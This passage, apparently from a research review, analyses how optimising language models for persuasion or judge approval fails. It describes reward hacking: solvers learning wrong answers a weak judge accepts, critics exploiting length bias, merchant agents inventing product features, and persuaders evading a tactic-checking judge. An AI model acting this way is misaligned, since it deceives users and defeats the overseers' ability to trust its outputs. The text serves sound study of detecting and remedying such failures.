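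The chatbots selling books hid their aim from the shopper because their instructions told them to. In the booking experiment, by contrast, no instruction mentioned the trainer's filter, but selection favoured behaviour that the filter would miss. That is a reason to count such a model as adversarial in its effects, whatever one thinks about its goals.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) both cite a study of real evaluators by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. But misleading an evaluator about correctness is a narrower problem than targeting users. A model usually knows nothing about the person who will grade it, so it can learn only tricks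 that work on evaluators in general, whereas a user may tell a chatbot a great deal during a conversation.

### Do rival persuaders keep each other honest?

In economic theory, arguing back against a persuader with bad motives keeps the harm small only under some conditions. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or decrease the information people get, depending on which signals each persuader can send. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the idea that competition protects people comes from free speech law, limits on media ownership and courts in which two sides oppose each other.

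Direct opposition is a more favourable case. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse persuaders for whom one side's gain is the other's loss. If there are only two possible truths and the persuaders have something at stake, the receiver learns the truth in every equilibrium. Roughly, whenever uncertainty helps one side, the other gains by removing it. Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, found some laboratory support for competition, as two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did alone. But in these models, persuaders choose what evidence to produce and the receiver interprets it by Bayes' rule. The persuaders can't invent a confession or exploit a reader's habit of counting claims.

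In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who hadn't read the story, saw three rounds of arguments with quotations that a program had checked against the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

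Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a single adviser and 60% when they saw only the question. For language model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

The researchers also varied how strongly they selected for persuasion. The model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. As the models became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate in debates. With a single adviser it became less accurate, because selection improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending true answers and so had more room to improve at defending false ones. Selecting for persuasion therefore reduced truth sensitivity in the single-adviser setting, an effect for which the conspiracy experiments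 had given only suggestive evidence. The judge in these comparisons was a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, so the trend might not hold for people.

Debate may help partly because it changes the proxy. A debater has to beat an opponent, so advantages that both sides share cancel out. Suppose the true side's reasons are worth 10 points and the false side's are worth 4, and each side can add 20 points by exploiting the reader's biases. An advocate for the false side, arguing alone, moves the reader 24 points. In a debate, both sides still exploit the biases, but the two 20s cancel and the true side wins by 6.

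The cancellation fails if one side is better at exploiting biases. If the false side can add 28 points instead of 20, it wins by 2. In Khan and colleagues' accuracy tests, both debaters were copies of the same model, but opponents outside the laboratory are often unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots are more persuasive than even expert human debaters, so whoever can afford the better model might win with the weaker case.

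Checked quotations were also important. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge could not find out. They also warn that debate may not work as well with deceptive models, since theirs had been through training that favours honesty. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held, though arguing for the other side could lead to more elaborate and better arguments. If the true side wins because models are reluctant to argue for falsehoods, training them to win may weaken that reluctance.

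### Later debate experiments

Debate has produced weaker results without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose questions that about half of people would initially get wrong. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only slightly better than chance. Accuracy was about 50% with a single adviser.

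When language models were the judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of model judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of similar judges, a minority gave in to the majority more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong. Adding discussion among judges can therefore create another stage at which a wrong answer prevails because it is more persuasive.

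People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where they reached the right verdict 70.1% of the time after debates about contested factual claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why results differ so much. It found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, the critic may miss mistakes or lead the judge to doubt a correct answer.

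The models in these experiments had not been trained to win debates. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained theirs, using mathematics problems with known answers. One model wrote solutions and a weaker model judged them. When the solver trained alone on the judge's approval, its reward kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell, as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic was also trained to convince the judge that the solutions were wrong, the solver's accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed close to it. Training the solver on the correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised its accuracy to 77.3%.

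This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. The judge favoured long criticism, and the critic learned in training to exploit that. This is an unusually clear example of exploiting a bias, because the critic's gains came from length and the problems had known answers. It also happened in a contest meant to keep both sides honest. In the basic version the solver couldn't reply, so it had no chance to offset the critic's advantage by writing at length too.

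Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In another, Gould and colleagues selected critiques for persuasiveness without training the critic. The critic improved accuracy, but selecting its most persuasive critiques added little.

### Competing without answering back

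Competitors in a market often promote their own products without responding to each other's claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace where language models wrote product listings and could see their competitors' listings. Buyers preferred listings with more attractive features. Under competitive pressure, the models invented features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest.

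Here each merchant's best response to a rival's false claim was to make one too. If one seller falsely calls a jacket waterproof, the other can say the same of its own jacket, but it has no way to show in the listing that the rival is lying. The false claims may cancel out in their effect on sales, as biases do in an even debate, but the buyer still gets a jacket that isn't waterproof.

Merchants made up far less when lying lost them sales by lowering their reputation and the system prompted them to consider why their rating had fallen. So the high rate of lying came more from its rewards than from any fixed tendency of the models. Stronger competition can undo incentives for honesty. In the simulated markets of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), combining reputation scores with seller guarantees nearly ended deception when sellers faced high platform fees or financial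 distress. In a price war, the combination left deception about as common as reputation scores alone did.

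## Tests and remedies that separate the four failures

Reputation scores and seller guarantees are remedies for bad incentives. They don't help a health department whose leaflet won by luck. The department therefore has to find out which failure it has before it picks a remedy, and it can't do that from the leaflet's score alone.

### One test for each variety

*Regressional* Goodhart is the easiest to check. If much of the winner's lead came from chance, the lead shrinks on new readers. A retest doesn't remove the effects of bias, false evidence or a judge's mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver alone against their weaker judge, its reward kept rising even on problems it had never trained on, while its accuracy on them fell.

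Regressional Goodhart adds bias as well as luck to the winning draft. Finding that bias requires measuring reasons and bias in the losing drafts too, then checking whether the winner has about as much of each as their spread across the drafts predicts.

The test for *extremal* Goodhart is to vary optimization strength. The department could take the highest-scoring of 4, 16, 64 and 256 drafts and ask experts to rate the evidence in each winner. If regressional Goodhart is the only problem and everything follows a bell curve, the evidence gets better at every step, though by less than the score suggests. In an extremal failure, the evidence gets better and then worse. Testing only two levels is not enough, because a drop between them might mean the score was a bad guide all along. Majka and El-Mhamdi define a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the proxy stays informative and the goal climbs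 to its maximum. Finding no drop at 256 drafts doesn't establish that case, since the drop might come at ten thousand.

*Causal* Goodhart can occur without any search for a high-scoring leaflet, so the department can test for it with one ordinary leaflet. It changes a feature that doesn't affect the evidence, such as replacing "90% survive" with "10% die", and randomly assigns readers to one version or the other. Adding figures wouldn't be a suitable change, because they may add evidence. If attitudes differ between the two groups, the text can raise the score without giving readers better reasons. Nobody selected the leaflet for its score, so luck in selection can't explain the difference, and an ordinary leaflet isn't an extreme case.

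*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in a working system. A model had to identify defects and give its rationale, which an automated judge then assessed. When a revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of passing rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

To test for *adversarial* Goodhart, the department changes what the writers stand to gain or what they know about the measure. It could pay half of them a flat fee and the other half per point of attitude change, or tell only some of them that inspectors will read their work. Targeting, such as more fear in leaflets for anxious readers, and concealment, such as less manipulation wherever the inspectors look, would be better signs of an adversarial failure than persuasiveness alone. A writer who earns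 more per point may write more persuasive leaflets simply by looking harder for good evidence.

### Which tests researchers have run

| Study | Retest | Vary strength | Randomize a feature | Vary stake or knowledge | What the result allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues; Buttenheim and colleagues | On held-out data | No | One phrase | No | Most of the best text's lead was chance |
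| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No | A bundle of tactics | No, both versions had a covert goal | The tactics usually added little |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Built in | One step | Whole prompts | No | Selection added persuasion that the number of claims doesn't explain |
| Costello and colleagues | No | No | Side argued | No | Unsure people moved about as far towards false claims |
| *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* | New trials, same juror | Several steps | No | No | Training on belief shift increases fabrication |
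| El and Zou | On people, for sales | Before and after training | No | No | Gains reached people, with small and uneven side effects |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Before and after training | Cues about the user | No | Reward alone can produce targeting of simulated users |
| Salvi and colleagues | No | No | Warning and labels | Yes, by instruction | Advice follows the seller's interest |
| Kenton and colleagues | New problems, same judge | Several steps | No | A rival added | Accuracy rises and then falls when a solver trains alone |

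Hackenburg and colleagues' design already includes a retest, because they trained their reward model on one set of conversations and used it to choose replies for different people. The 2.3 points that the reward model added with the Llama models are therefore not inflated by selecting replies that scored well by chance.

The studies that varied strength in several steps used models as the audience, as did Khan and colleagues when they compared levels of selection. The studies with human audiences mostly varied instructions. The department would most like a comparison that measures both the quality of the reasons and the use of biases at several levels of selection with human readers, but none of these studies made one.

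Changing a chatbot's instructions is also a weak way to change its stake in the outcome. A chatbot prompted to sell a book gains nothing from a sale, so the results of Salvi and colleagues are better evidence of what such a chatbot can do than of what it would come to do under pressure.

### Reading the varieties off a training curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried to infer the varieties of failure from one curve. They wanted to know how hard one can optimize against a reward model before real quality suffers. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimized a language model against each one, and tracked the scores from both the smaller model and the large one.

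When they picked the best of n replies, true quality followed

quality = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the replies from what the model normally writes, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at 1.0 with the best of about 150 replies and returns to its starting level with the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted their results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula.

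"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links regressional Goodhart to α, the initial slope of its quality curve, because ordinary noise would not make quality fall. It attributes the later fall, which β describes, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because hard optimization produces texts unlike those the reward model learned from.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that causal Goodhart will look much like regressional Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimizing for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Selecting for noise would have the same effect on the curve of true reward against optimization. The paper describes its models as too weak for adversarial Goodhart to appear.

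This was a reasonable guess about the causes, but the curve can't confirm it. Separating the effect of length from noise would require changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same. Persuasion adds a further problem, because the curve compares a reward model with the judgements it imitates. In a message test those judgements would be readers' changes in attitude, and a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still score a frightening story highly if it changed attitudes. Gao and colleagues mention a similar gap between what raters choose and what they want, but leave it out of their experiment.

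Later work made the curve look harder to interpret. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the true standard for the rest. If the only failure were regressional and everything were normally distributed, a proxy's accuracy would determine how much quality is lost to over-optimization. Some pairs behaved as predicted, but others with similar accuracy behaved quite differently.

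The most useful accuracy check also depended on the strength of optimization. The proxy's ability to distinguish middling replies from poor ones mattered most for picking the best of several replies, while its ability to distinguish the best replies from middling ones mattered most for reinforcement learning. A department that checks its reward model on ordinary leaflets may therefore learn little about how it will rank extraordinary ones.

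*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examined this fall in quality. The reward models it tested had light-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors were very rare. Such errors can't cause a fall if they are independent of quality, so the paper concludes that error and quality were probably related in Gao and colleagues' experiments. One of its examples shows how this can matter even when the proxy is right on average. If the score is exact for very good and very bad drafts but noisy for middling ones, nearly all the highest scorers will be middling drafts that got lucky, and searching harder will stop turning up better reasons.

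Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't have to make true quality rise and then fall. Wahi summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A rise and fall is therefore evidence of something beyond ordinary noise, but the cause could be a change in what good writing looks like at the extremes, a link between error and quality, or both.

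### Objections to the four categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart is hardly Goodhart's law. The law is supposed to describe a measure that stops being good once people target it. In the basketball example, height was an imperfect guide to ability before anyone selected on it, and selection didn't make it worse. The post suggests keeping the name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation brings.

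This seems right as a point about the name, but the category is useful as a baseline. We can use it to predict how much luck and bias a winner should contain when nothing else has gone wrong. Without that prediction, we couldn't tell whether a winner contains too much.

The same post calls the "adversarial" category too broad. The other categories describe how a proxy and a goal diverge statistically, while this one describes who was involved, so a single failure can be both adversarial and extremal. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had admitted this category was less clear than the others. He added that failures with several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, the department can learn why the proxy failed by testing the writers' stakes, but it still needs one of the other tests to learn how the proxy failed.

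*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes one of several proposals for dividing the category further. It distinguishes an agent that shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluator measures from one that makes its work harder to evaluate, though its account of the second is only a conjecture. A persuader that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes is hard to evaluate, but nothing suggests that the chatbots in those experiments made so many claims to make evaluation harder.

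*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* separates rewards with the wrong maximum from rewards with the wrong increments. Paying a persuader only when someone crosses the midpoint of a 100-point attitude scale would be an example of the second. The persuader would concentrate on people at 45 and ignore people at 5, even if moving someone from 5 to 40 would take much better reasons.

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, starts again from causal diagrams, which show what affects what. Someone who acts on a proxy can be wrong about three things:

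- structure, such as thinking that more figures make the reasons better
- function, such as thinking that the twentieth claim adds as much as the second
- randomness, such as thinking that huge errors are rarer than they are

Each mistake can arise in three ways. The person may have learned the wrong relationship, the world may have changed since they learned it, or their own action may have changed it. In this scheme, extremal Goodhart is a mistake about function and causal Goodhart is a mistake about structure. Adversarial Goodhart is one way the world can change between learning and acting. Regressional Goodhart occurs when an action affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. For example, a frightening story changes attitudes directly as well as through any good reasons it gives.

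The newer scheme uses one vocabulary throughout and shows what the department should measure again. It also makes regressional and causal failures look alike, as Gao and colleagues had expected. Its weakness when applied to persuasion is that it treats a dishonest writer as just another change in the environment. It therefore gives no particular reason to look for targeting or concealment, the easiest signs of such a writer to check.

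### Matching remedies to failures

More data reduces failures due to chance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, and beyond that point more comparisons raised true quality. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many helped substantially. For the health department, more data means more readers per draft. But in the earlier example with a hundred drafts, larger tests also raised the winner's bias.

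To reduce an extremal failure, developers collect fresh ratings of what the model has started to write and retrain the reward model on them. More ratings of ordinary leaflets would help little, because they contain little information about extraordinary ones. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this process during reinforcement learning add βd log k to the final quality. This offsets some of the extremal loss but doesn't reduce the regressional part in α or, in persuasion, correct for readers' biases.

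The alternative is to limit optimization by testing fewer drafts, training for fewer steps, or penalizing the model for moving away from how it normally writes. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty doesn't help when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the best moment to stop without some measure of the true goal.

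Limits also do little against causal failures. In Wahi's example, a small edit was enough to satisfy the judge, and Wahi warns that limiting the length of an edit does not limit how much it changes behaviour. If regressional Goodhart is the only problem, a limit does harm, because testing more drafts would on average have given the department a winner with better reasons.

Causal failures require scoring how a message persuades as well as how much it persuades. The Old Bailey prosecutors, for example, were penalized for using strategies on a forbidden list. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to build this distinction into the reward model. It separates features that determine how good a reply is from features such as length and style, and makes the reward insensitive to the second group.

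That is harder to do for persuasion, because fear and message length may really cause attitude change. If they do, a model that predicts attitude change should use them, and someone has to decide separately which features ought to count. This is hard to decide for some features, such as the number of facts in a leaflet.

Scoring the method also reintroduces chance, because the judge can make mistakes. The judge that checked the Gemini conversations for manipulative tactics, for example, was unreliable on difficult cases. If the department searches thousands of drafts for one that persuades well and passes such a judge, it will tend to find drafts whose tactics the judge missed. A writer who knows the list of tactics can also get past the judge deliberately by using one that isn't on it.

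The department can counter adversarial failures by changing the incentives. It can pay a flat fee, inspect at random, or reward a rival for finding faults. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, a solver training alone exploited it sooner, but a debate with an extra round for the solver's reply made up for the weaker judge. Training also raised the model's accuracy even when they told it to misbehave, so the rewards evidently outweighed the instruction.

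Good incentives don't help with the department's own selection, even if every writer is honest. An instruction to be truthful greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories, but it doesn't affect the choice between "90% survive" and "10% die", because both are equally true.

### An experiment on people

One experiment could run all four tests. Researchers would choose a dozen everyday health decisions on which few people have firm views, such as whether to take vitamin D in winter. For each decision, experts would compile a file of evidence. Half the files would contain plenty of support for the recommendation, and the rest would contain little. Every reader would rate their agreement with the recommendation from 0 to 100 before and after reading a leaflet, and would read a correction at the end.

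In the main part, a language model writes 256 leaflets per topic from the file. A reward model trained on other readers' responses picks the best leaflet from sets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and new readers see the selected leaflets. Each selected leaflet has three versions: the original, one with its false claims removed, and a plain rewrite that states the remaining evidence once in neutral terms. The difference in attitude change between the first two versions is the effect of false evidence, and the difference between the last two is an estimate of bias leverage. Readers also answer comprehension questions to check whether the plain version persuades less only because it is harder to follow.

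Experts who have not seen the scores would judge the quality of the reasons. They would check each claim, as the fact-checking model did for Costello and colleagues, and estimate how much the true and relevant claims should change a careful reader's view. Readers' own ratings would not be adequate, as the conspiracy experiments showed. Coders would also mark known bias triggers in all the drafts, including those not selected.

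The design also has two smaller parts. In one, readers get an unselected leaflet that states the key figure in terms of either benefit or harm. In the other, human writers work from the same files. Half earn a flat fee and half are paid per point, and half of each group know that inspectors will check their work. Each writer produces one leaflet for anxious readers and one for everyone else.

| Variety | Harder selection | Figure reworded, nothing selected | Pay or inspection changed |
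|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Reasons and bias rise in a fixed ratio, and the actual lead falls short of the predicted one | No prediction | No prediction |
| Extremal | Reasons rise and then fall, sooner where the file is thin | No prediction | No prediction |
| Causal | No fall needed, since the effect is present without selection | Attitudes differ, reasons don't | No prediction |
| Adversarial | No prediction | No prediction | Pay per point brings more bias, mostly for anxious readers or where nobody inspects |

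If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups takes about 1,570 readers in each. The test needs 25 groups: 15 for the selection part, one for the rewording, eight for the writers' leaflets (as written and in plain versions), and one control. That comes to about 39,000 people, half as many as took part in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

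Even with that many, readers' answers couldn't confirm the regressional prediction about bias. With the spreads assumed for the hundred drafts, the best of 256 would have only about 0.4 points more bias than an average draft. The experiment could detect a much larger rise, which would count against a purely regressional explanation, but it couldn't distinguish a 0.4-point rise from no rise. The coders' counts could help, because marking bias triggers in thousands of drafts costs far less than testing each draft on readers.
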